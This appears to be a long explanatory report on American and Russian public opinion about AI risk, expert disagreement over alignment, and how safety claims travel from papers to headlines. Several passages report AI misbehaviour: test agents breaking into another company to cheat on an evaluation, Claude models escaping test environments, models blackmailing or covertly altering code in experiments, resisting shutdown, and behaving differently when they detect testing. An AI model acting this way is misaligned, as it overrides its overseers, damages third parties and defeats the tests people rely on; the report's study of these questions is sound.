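# Public beliefs about whether AI risk is solved, and how news of technical safety advances shapes them

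## What it would mean for AI risk to be solved, and how a safety claim reaches the public

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems do serious harm, either because people use them to cause it or because the systems behave in ways nobody wanted. AI companies and university researchers regularly announce technical results meant to make these systems safer, and news outlets report some of those results to the public, most of whom will never read the research. A safety claim is a public statement that a technical result makes an AI system, or AI in general, less dangerous. Such claims may change perceived control, which is a person's belief that somebody has AI risk under control, whether through technical means, company practice or law. That belief can be stronger or weaker than the results justify.

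AI risk includes misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses the system for a harmful purpose; Mother Jones gives help with bioweapons and ransomware as examples. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system does damage while pursuing a goal or test that its developers set badly. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct the systems. People discuss it mostly in connection with superintelligence, a still-theoretical AI that would surpass the most capable humans.

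Real events do not always fit neatly into one category of risk. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Hundreds of the agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to try to cheat on the test. Mother Jones treats this as a glimpse of what a more powerful system might do in pursuit of its goals. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, blames bad engineering. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he thinks the agents did what their operators asked, in poorly sealed test environments.

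### What the technical work tries to show

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, describes superalignment as the same problem for systems more capable than the people supervising them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, which is sticking to given objectives, from value alignment, which is carrying a set of principles over into situations unlike those in training. He thinks value alignment is harder, as The Indian Express reports in *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*.

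The most familiar check is safety testing, in which developers put a system into many situations and record what it does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has an automated tool called Petri that searches for deception and similar failures. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that the company's controlled experiments have caught leading models in simulated blackmail and in covertly changing code. Tests can reveal failures, but they cannot prove that none remain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that showed failures during limited internal use which the tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then reopened access on a restricted basis. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict all behaviour.

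A second difficulty with testing is that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. Interpretability research, which reads a model's internal workings to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does, could help with this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in his late-2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a more capable model can get better at behaving well in a test, but is not clearly any better at not thinking about the test while it does so. His argument is a reason to expect interpretability to help, but it does not demonstrate that researchers can already read a large model reliably.

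Formal verification sounds the most final of these methods, and readers can easily take "proof" to mean more than it does. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as described in a model, meets a stated specification. ("Model" here means a mathematical description, not an AI model.) Engineers first write the specification, φ, a precise statement such as "no message from this program reaches an outside address". They then write the model, M, which describes how the program and its surroundings work. The proof establishes M ⊨ φ, which means that φ holds in every case M allows. This is stronger than testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried.

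But the theorem protects people only if two other claims, which are not theorems, are also true. M has to match the real machine, and φ has to capture what people care about. If a technician plugs in a cable that M leaves out, the proof remains valid even though the program is now connected to the internet. Similar failures do happen, with or without a prior proof. Eastern Eye reports that Claude models got out of test environments and into real computer systems in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, and that misconfigured environments contributed. There is also no agreed mathematical statement of "does what people intend" that could serve as φ.

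### Four beliefs behind the word "solved"

When somebody says that AI risk is solved, or that "they've fixed it", the person may believe any of the following:

- Developers have fixed one named failure.
- Researchers have solved the general technical problem of alignment.
- A company or a government has the matter in hand.
- The remaining risk is low.

Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals other customers' balances when asked in rhyme. The bank retrains it, and the trick stops working. A customer tries it herself and is satisfied that the bank has fixed the fault. Without contradicting herself, she may still think that nobody knows how to prevent such tricks in general, and that someone will find another one in a different language. She may also think that the bank acted only because a newspaper called, and that next year's version, which can move money, is much more dangerous.

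Hubinger's essay gives the technical version of her doubt. He considers most current models fairly well aligned. He argues that the misbehaviour developers have met so far is the easy kind because the models do it openly, often spelling out the bad reasoning in readable text, so developers can see it and train it away. He expects the hard part to come with systems whose work people can no longer check, and with long training on tasks such as running a business, where acquiring resources and influence helps a model succeed. An older essay, Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, compared the study of weak systems to testing human medicine only on mice. Part of that comparison is out of date, since today's models do deceive in experiments, but Hubinger has the same worry about the step up to far more capable systems.

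Even "the general problem" has more than one meaning. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved only if people can safely draw out the main useful abilities of superintelligent agents. Some stricter definitions also require that people could then go on safely to still more powerful agents. He also points out that people could avoid failure without solving the problem, by declining to build such agents or giving up some of the benefits. So the risk might be low even with alignment unsolved. When a technical fix is announced, such as Yoshua Bengio's, readers have to work out whether it is meant to solve alignment, and by which definition, or to lower the risk without solving it.

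### What specialists say

Calling the public overconfident or underconfident requires a benchmark. Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, so the benchmark is what specialists say.

Hubinger and Pachocki come fairly close to agreeing that nobody has solved alignment in general. On 9 September 2026, after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote on X that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to do so. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, also quoted his estimate that the chance of AI killing everybody within a decade is above 10%. Three days earlier, in an essay that OpenAI published, Pachocki had called for extreme caution. He made a narrower claim about alignment than Hubinger did, which was that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well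 enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jan Leike, another Anthropic alignment researcher, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

Even people who dismiss talk of extinction can share this view. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 and blames the people who spread it for making the AI companies richer. He adds that none of the safety work they have sponsored has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

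Researchers disagree about how large the remaining risk is. LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work; he expects current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Optimists argue that models trained on vast amounts of human writing seem to pick up an understanding of human values, and that progress has been gradual enough for developers to fail, learn and repair. Leike responds that the field is still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman.

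Some of these people combine the four beliefs in ways that a single question about "AI risk" would miss. LeCun thinks the danger is small and the companies are incompetent at security. Hubinger called the risk from present models low in a follow-up post that appears in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, but he fears superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

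Posts and interviews are not a sample. Field (2025) tried to get one for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may escape control, because advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. Respondents who leaned towards the tool view also knew less of the safety literature. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always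 just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. Knowing the idea of "instrumental convergence" (that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the danger overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worried people may also have read the literature because they were worried. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

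In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that the danger of catastrophe is generally overstated. At least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

All this makes it hard to score the accuracy of public beliefs. Someone who believes that researchers have solved alignment is overconfident by almost any specialist's standard. But someone who believes that the risk of extinction is tiny agrees with LeCun and disagrees with Hubinger, and nobody can say whether that belief is correct. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* goes further and calls the percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. That seems fair about their precision, though a guess from someone who works on the problem daily is still somewhat informative.

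### From the laboratory to the reader

A safety claim usually begins with an experiment. A team applies a method to one or a few AI models and counts how often some bad behaviour still occurs. The team's paper contains most of the caveats, such as the size of the model tested or the narrowness of the test. The abstract has room for few of them, so findings can appear stronger there than in the body of the paper. Field's survey is an example, though it concerns opinion, not a safety method. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Reporting that makes a result look stronger or more useful than the study shows is called spin, and it does not require bad faith.

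The company's announcement follows the paper, often alongside a product, and the company picks which results to feature and what to compare them with. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI presented its new model, Astra, as its most aligned yet, days before Pachocki's essay appeared. "Most aligned yet" compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models, but a hurried reader can take it to mean "aligned". Pachocki wrote that much more progress is required as models become more capable, but this caveat appears in an essay of nearly 3,000 words.

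A journalist then has a few paragraphs to report the claim, and an editor has about a dozen words for the headline. Both have to use framing, which means selecting and wording facts so that one reading of an issue stands out. Fortune's headline on the LeCun interview attaches his phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction. In Forlini's text, LeCun uses the phrase about the recent incidents with rogue agents, and says he is not worried "at all" about extinction. The headline keeps the gist but moves the quotation from one risk to another. Coverage of warnings can also be selective. CBS News quoted Hubinger's first post but not his remark that present models pose little risk, while Hindustan Times carried both. Reporting can also restore what an announcement left out, by adding an outside critic's view or an earlier failure.

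When a safety claim finally reaches readers, they already have an opinion of whoever is making it. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the warnings from Hubinger and Coxon might be partly "PR and marketing", according to Vesti.bg's *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC's report. Someone who discounts a company's warnings as salesmanship has at least as much reason to discount its reassurances. A more trusting reader may learn that one failure has been fixed and wrongly conclude that the whole problem has been solved, even if everything they read was true.

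### What each kind of study can show

Researchers use different methods to study different steps in this chain. A single poll records what people believe at one time, in response to one wording, but seldom shows why they believe it. Repeated polls can show that opinion changed after an announcement, but rarely that the announcement caused the change. In one week of September 2026, for example, the public could have been reacting to Pachocki's essay, Coxon's resignation or Hubinger's post. Scholars can compare papers, press releases and articles to find where a caveat was dropped, but they can't tell from the texts whether any reader was misled.

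Survey experiments are the best tool for establishing cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign different texts to respondents, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. But the setting is artificial, because people read one text once and usually answer within minutes, which is not how people follow the news. Experiments on announced breakthroughs in medicine, climate or transport use the same method, but they bear on AI only by analogy. Several of them study moral hazard, which means taking less care, or supporting less prevention, because a remedy seems to exist or to be on its way.

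Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which members of the public read about an advance in alignment and then say whether they think AI risk is solved. Field came close unintentionally in a survey of experts. He gave each expert one of four passages and asked about their beliefs before and after reading it. Three passages were warnings, and the fourth, his baseline, was a WIRED article about a technical safeguard, "A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI". He found no clear difference between the passages' effects. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, roughly twenty per passage, and all of them had a background in machine learning.

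## What polls find about public confidence that AI is under control

Opinion polls are the most direct evidence of whether people think AI is under control, and U.S. results are fairly consistent. Between late 2025 and October 2026, pollsters asked Americans in several ways whether they trust AI companies or the government to keep AI safe, and no more than about a third expressed confidence in either. Pollsters have asked much less about the technical work, so it is harder to tell how many people think researchers know how to make AI behave as intended.

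How a pollster finds respondents affects how seriously to take small differences between polls. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, builds its panel by drawing American households at random and contacting them by mail, email, telephone or in person. The Quinnipiac University Poll has live interviewers call random telephone numbers. Other pollsters use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer online questionnaires, and weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting can't fully correct for whatever makes a person sign up, and CBS News (2026), which polls with the firm YouGov, notes that its margin of error doesn't include this selection bias. A gap of three or four points between two polls therefore means very little, though most of the interesting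 gaps are much bigger.

### Fear of extinction and of losing control

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned and 35% who are somewhat concerned. Another 25% are not so concerned or not concerned at all.

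The 73% can include people who think extinction is unlikely, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% can honestly be "somewhat concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do. The share is much lower when pollsters ask how likely extinction is. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). An ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Both figures are much closer to the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were "very concerned" than to the 73% total.

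In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, so only around 2% both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. Jain's headline presents this as not caring, which is more than the poll shows. Voters had to rank AI against all their other concerns, and people may also leave out a problem they feel powerless over. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press for a different poll, talked about the Terminator films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

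Most people also worry more about other AI risks than about loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). When asked to compare loss of control with economic disruption, voters lean towards the economy as the bigger worry, according to *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank.

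This limits how much we can learn from people's worry about whether they believe in a technical solution. Even a well-aligned system could help a user who intends harm, so someone who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots could fully believe that researchers had solved alignment and still give Quinnipiac the same worried answer. Expectations about jobs make worry even harder to interpret. In the September CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects.

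### Trust in the companies

Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worry that AI companies "have not gone far enough" to keep AI from seriously harming society.

That 73% is the share of people who think current efforts are inadequate. It doesn't show whether they blame bad motives, lack of time or an unsolved technical problem, so it isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. Of the same respondents, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Someone who believed everything Anthropic and OpenAI published that month would also have said that the companies had not done enough yet.

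Quinnipiac found that only 3% of adults have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% have some, 29% have not so much and 45% have none at all. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 12% trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety", 70% distrusted them and 19% were not sure. Most of the questionnaire concerned a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and several later questions tested ways of attacking that bill. The trust question came first, so the partisan material that followed can't have influenced the answers to it.

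People can distrust AI companies' motives without doubting their competence. In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May 2026, 78% said that AI companies are trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, and 78% said to replace human workers, but 71% also said to make scientific and medical advances. So a good share of the public sees these companies as both self-interested and serious about science. These people might well believe a company's announcement of a safety breakthrough but doubt that the company will use it when doing so costs money.

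Some groups are exceptions to the general distrust. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked voters who should regulate AI. Men and voters over 65 preferred Congress, but women and younger voters leaned towards letting the technology industry monitor its own products. Only 11% picked the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation.

### Trust in government

The same CBS poll in May had the best-worded American question on whether people think the law will keep AI under control. CBS asked whether federal policy "will, or will not, make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". 6% said it certainly will and 26% said it probably will, while 47% said it probably will not and 20% said it certainly will not. Respondents were asked for a forecast, and the wording doesn't assume that AI is dangerous. However, "appropriate ways" is vague, so one respondent may have thought of students cheating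 and another of bioweapons.

Among Republicans, 52% thought government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, compared with 24% of independents and 20% of Democrats. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that majorities in every age group and at every education level were doubtful. Because the president is a Republican, some of the partisan gap probably reflects trust in him more than views about AI.

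In a poll published by the Associated Press and NORC on 8 October 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump is handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it, according to a longer version of the story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

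Even so, people want the government to act. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that presses for regulation of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These answers don't contradict the pessimistic forecast in the CBS poll, because people can want the government to act and doubt that it will.

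Questions about importance are also easy to misread, because people may call it extremely important to keep AI under control whether they think it is firmly under control today or think control has already slipped. AP-NORC's eight in ten therefore include people with opposite beliefs about whether AI is under control now, and the poll's results don't separate them.

### What people believe about the systems themselves

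A few surveys ask more directly about the technology. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted between 7 and 16 October 2025. The survey asked whether generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or music) "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of the respondents, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed, 33.3% at least somewhat disagreed, and 25.2% chose the middle answer.

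That could be the most widely held belief in control in any of these polls, and because it is about the machines, it requires no trust in companies or governments. But the statement can reasonably be read in more than one way. Someone who has only ever typed questions into ChatGPT and received answers may agree because that is how the product works. Another person may hold the "tool" view that Field found among some AI researchers, and mean that the software could never escape its operators' control. Agreement also didn't imply confidence in unsupervised AI, since only 22.3% agreed that the systems can make the right decisions without human supervision and 52.8% disagreed.

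Eom and colleagues also came close to asking whether a specific technical problem is solved. Chatbots sometimes state false things as fact, which developers call hallucination, and one common remedy is to let the chatbot look things up online. In the survey, 8.6% of respondents agreed with the statement "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up", while 67.6% disagreed and 23.7% took no side. More respondents, 18%, agreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth out of AI.

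Few Americans believe in a complete fix for AI's wrong answers that sound real, the one failure that ordinary users meet regularly. More than half of the sample (53.3%) said they had seen AI give them such an answer, which may make them more sceptical of exaggerated claims. It's not obvious that the same scepticism would carry over to deception or resistance to shutdown. Hardly anybody has seen these at first hand, so readers who hear that a laboratory has fixed one of them have no experience of their own to check the claim against.

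Some evidence suggests that people know less about those failures. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer knew that AI systems can already take steps to avoid being shut down. Among those who scored high on sixteen such questions about AI capabilities, 77% said the possibility of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers.

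The link between knowledge and worry is partly built into the test, so it doesn't by itself show that knowledge makes people worry. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive and can resist shutdown, which are also reasons to worry about control. People might have ranked quite differently on a quiz about the progress of safety research.

The survey also found that frequent users and people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert tended to share the views of the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for the companies. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, has a similar finding. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge".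 If so, heavy users may be the most likely to accept a reassuring safety claim, though neither survey tested that.

Bryson Gillette also asked how people expect AI development to go. Three quarters thought somebody would build "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals, and half of all respondents expected it to come with minimal safeguards. Sixty-seven percent expected somebody to build superhuman AI, and 23% expected something to prevent it. The 23% figure is hard to interpret because the survey's summary combines prevention by the government with prevention by the course of the technology. Someone who expects a ban has a very different reason to feel safe from someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible.

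### Demand for proof of safety

Several pollsters have asked whether companies should stop developing advanced AI until someone shows it is safe. Support depends heavily on the other options respondents are given. The AI Policy Institute asked voters several versions of the question in one survey, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording. Two versions included nearly the same option, a temporary ban on building more powerful systems until research proved them safe.

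| Poll | What respondents chose between | Support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, one of them to stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The ban, or no regulation of AI systems | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds |
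| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies show that they can control it | 82% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same voters, but an industry lobbyist could cite the top one and a campaigner the bottom one. The two questions about a ban give the cleanest comparison, since the population, the day and almost all of the wording were the same, yet support differed by 42 points. The institute interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. The September CBS poll is consistent with this, since very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely and most preferred to slow it down.

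In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% of respondents chose one of two cautious positions on superhuman AI. Thirty percent of all respondents wanted nobody ever to develop it, and about 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. News of an alignment breakthrough ought to matter most to the second group, because its members have already said that a technical result could change their minds. The survey did not ask them what would count as confirmation or who would have to provide it.

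Some people may want human oversight of AI even after it has been shown to work, judging by a poll question about medicine. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose only the human and 3% only the AI, so 95% wanted a person involved. Reading a scan is very different from controlling a superhuman system, but this is one of the few cases where a pollster asked people to assume a technical success.

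Most people also want someone other than the developer to check whether AI is safe. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. In a Demand Progress poll, 86% also preferred minimum national standards to letting developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

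Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The AI Policy Institute's three statements about control each drew between 82% and 86% agreement, and none came with an opposing argument. The most popular was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", which respondents could agree with without giving anything up. When the institute asked about government safety testing of AI models, it gave arguments on both sides, and 59% supported the testing. That is a different policy, so the gap can't be due to wording alone, but real support for the three control statements is probably no higher than the agreement they drew.

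One of the statements is more flawed because it combined two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. A voter who thinks the risk is serious but wants Congress to stay out of it can't answer accurately, and neither can one who thinks the risk is small but wouldn't mind Congress looking into it. The 84% who agreed therefore can't all be counted as believing there is a serious risk of losing control.

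Agree/disagree items can also hide differences between groups. Democrats and Republicans came within one point of each other on whether companies should have to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI. The partisan gap is much easier to see when a question allows for degrees of worry. In a poll on 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

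Whether older or younger people seem more worried about AI depends on the question. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned, compared with 41% of those under 35. When Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI will be for society, 57.4% of the youngest adults chose one of the two highest levels of risk, the largest share of any age group, compared with 44.1% of people over 65, the smallest. One possible explanation is that many young people are both excited and frightened. The institute asked them to weigh one feeling against the other, while Eom and colleagues asked about risks and benefits separately.

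A "not sure" option matters more in polls on this subject than in most, because so few people have thought about it. Two polls suggest that when the option is missing, undecided people mostly choose the less worried answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered it in February, and 16% took it, while 63% said too quickly, 19% said about the right pace and 2% said too slowly. AP-NORC's published answers in October leave almost no room for the undecided, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The share saying AI is moving too fast is nearly the same in both polls, but the shares for the other two answers are higher in AP-NORC's.

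Trust in the companies shows the same pattern. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust and 24% had at least some. Demand Progress, which offered "not sure" as an answer, found 70% distrust and 12% trust. Distrust was similar in the two polls, but trust was half as high in the second. People with no real opinion seem to choose the mild, reassuring answer unless the pollster offers "not sure".

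This evidence is suggestive at best, because the polls in each pair took place months apart and the two trust questions differ in subject as well as wording. Results also differ between pollsters for reasons that are hard to identify. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 71% of respondents answered "too fast" in a 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist. But if the pattern is real, some of the modest confidence that polls find does not reflect belief. CBS's published answers did not include "not sure", so some of the 26% who said government policy "probably will" ensure appropriate use may have guessed to be polite.

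### A poll from Russia

A Russian poll asked about loss of control in a more balanced way than most American polls. The polling firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears that further development of AI could escape human control are more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real") reports that 18% said definitely justified, 41% more likely justified, 24% more likely exaggerated and 7% definitely exaggerated, while 10% could not say. The newspaper describes the first two groups as "more than 60%", but they add up to 59%.

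That is a majority, though much smaller than the 84% who agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement about losing control. Russians may worry less than Americans, but the Russian pollsters also named both sides, accepted "don't know" as an answer and did not mention legislators. Each of those choices would probably lower the figure in any country, so only asking the same question in both countries could show whether Russians worry less.

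The age pattern in Russia resembles the one the institute found. Among people over 60, 68% thought the fears justified and 24% thought them exaggerated. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figures were 49% and 41%. Respondents could also call the fears exaggerated for different reasons. A young Russian may think that engineers have the problem under control, or that AI will never be capable enough to escape human control, and only the first is a belief in a solution.

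### A question about the technical problem

None of the questions described so far asks whether researchers have solved the technical problem, and no combination of the answers can substitute for that question, because worry, distrust and belief in a solution can vary independently. A nurse might be sure that the laboratories have worked out how to keep AI obedient, but worry because she expects them to skip the expensive parts. Her brother might think nobody has solved anything, but not worry because he sees AI as just a more elaborate autocomplete. Nearly all these polls would make her look less confident in AI safety than him, even though she is the one who is overconfident about the technical problem.

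A question that could tell them apart might read as follows:

> AI companies want advanced AI systems to do what people intend, even when nobody is watching. As far as you know, which of these best describes the situation today?
>
> - Researchers know how to make any AI system do this, including future systems more capable than people.
> - Researchers know how to make today's systems do this, but not systems more capable than people.
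> - Researchers have fixed some failures in today's systems, but cannot yet make them do this reliably.
> - Researchers have made little or no progress.
> - I don't know.

Specialists disagree about which of the middle answers is right; Hubinger might choose the second, and others would insist on the third. But hardly any would defend the first, so the share of the public who chose it would be a fair measure of overconfidence whichever of them is right. The pollster should show "I don't know" on screen, because many people seem to need it, and should reverse the order of the other answers for half the sample. Separate questions should cover whether the companies will use the methods they have, whether the government will require them to, and how likely a catastrophe is.

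Two of the draft's answers sound moderate, which is a weakness because people who know nothing about a subject often pick moderate-sounding answers. One remedy is to ask everyone who claims to know the answer how sure they are, and then what they have read or heard that made them think so. The second question would also show whether anyone had a reported safety advance in mind.

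## How opinion moved as safety news and incidents arrived

No pollster seems to have asked the public repeatedly whether researchers have solved alignment, so any trend has to be inferred from related questions about worry, trust and regulation. Trend data on those is scarce too. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of AI opinion give only a snapshot, and that the two YouGov series it follows, on job automation and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, are updated only twice a year. YouGov also asks about AI ending the human race, but only periodically. A monthly series on that question would be very useful here, but none appears to exist.

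### Worry fell before it rose

In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults YouGov (2023) surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In a smaller YouGov survey that November, 43% were. By the end of 2024 the share had dropped to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) reports that it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

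The seven-point drop between November 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The April 2023 figure is a less reliable baseline because in that poll YouGov asked two other questions before the one on extinction, and those may have influenced the answers.

Gallup found a similar dip with a different question. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Concern about AI can therefore fall substantially, but both declines took more than a year, and neither pollster links its decline to a safety announcement. Growing familiarity with chatbots does not explain the dip well, because attitudes got worse again even as the share of Americans calling themselves knowledgeable about AI kept rising, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

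The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, according to a Pew table reprinted in The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Although the overall share barely changed after 2023, Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people over 65 it went from 61% to 59%.

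Quinnipiac's telephone polls show the steepest recent rise in pessimism about AI. The share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Some of that rise came from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four.

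### Confidence in regulators and companies

Public confidence that AI can be controlled has changed less than worry about it. In *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, Draeger (2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a Fox News poll in 2023 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36% in January 2026. He treats this as growing doubt, but if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be around four points, so there may have been no change.

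Other measures suggest that confidence fell slightly. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% over those eleven months. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two years of gradual improvement, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

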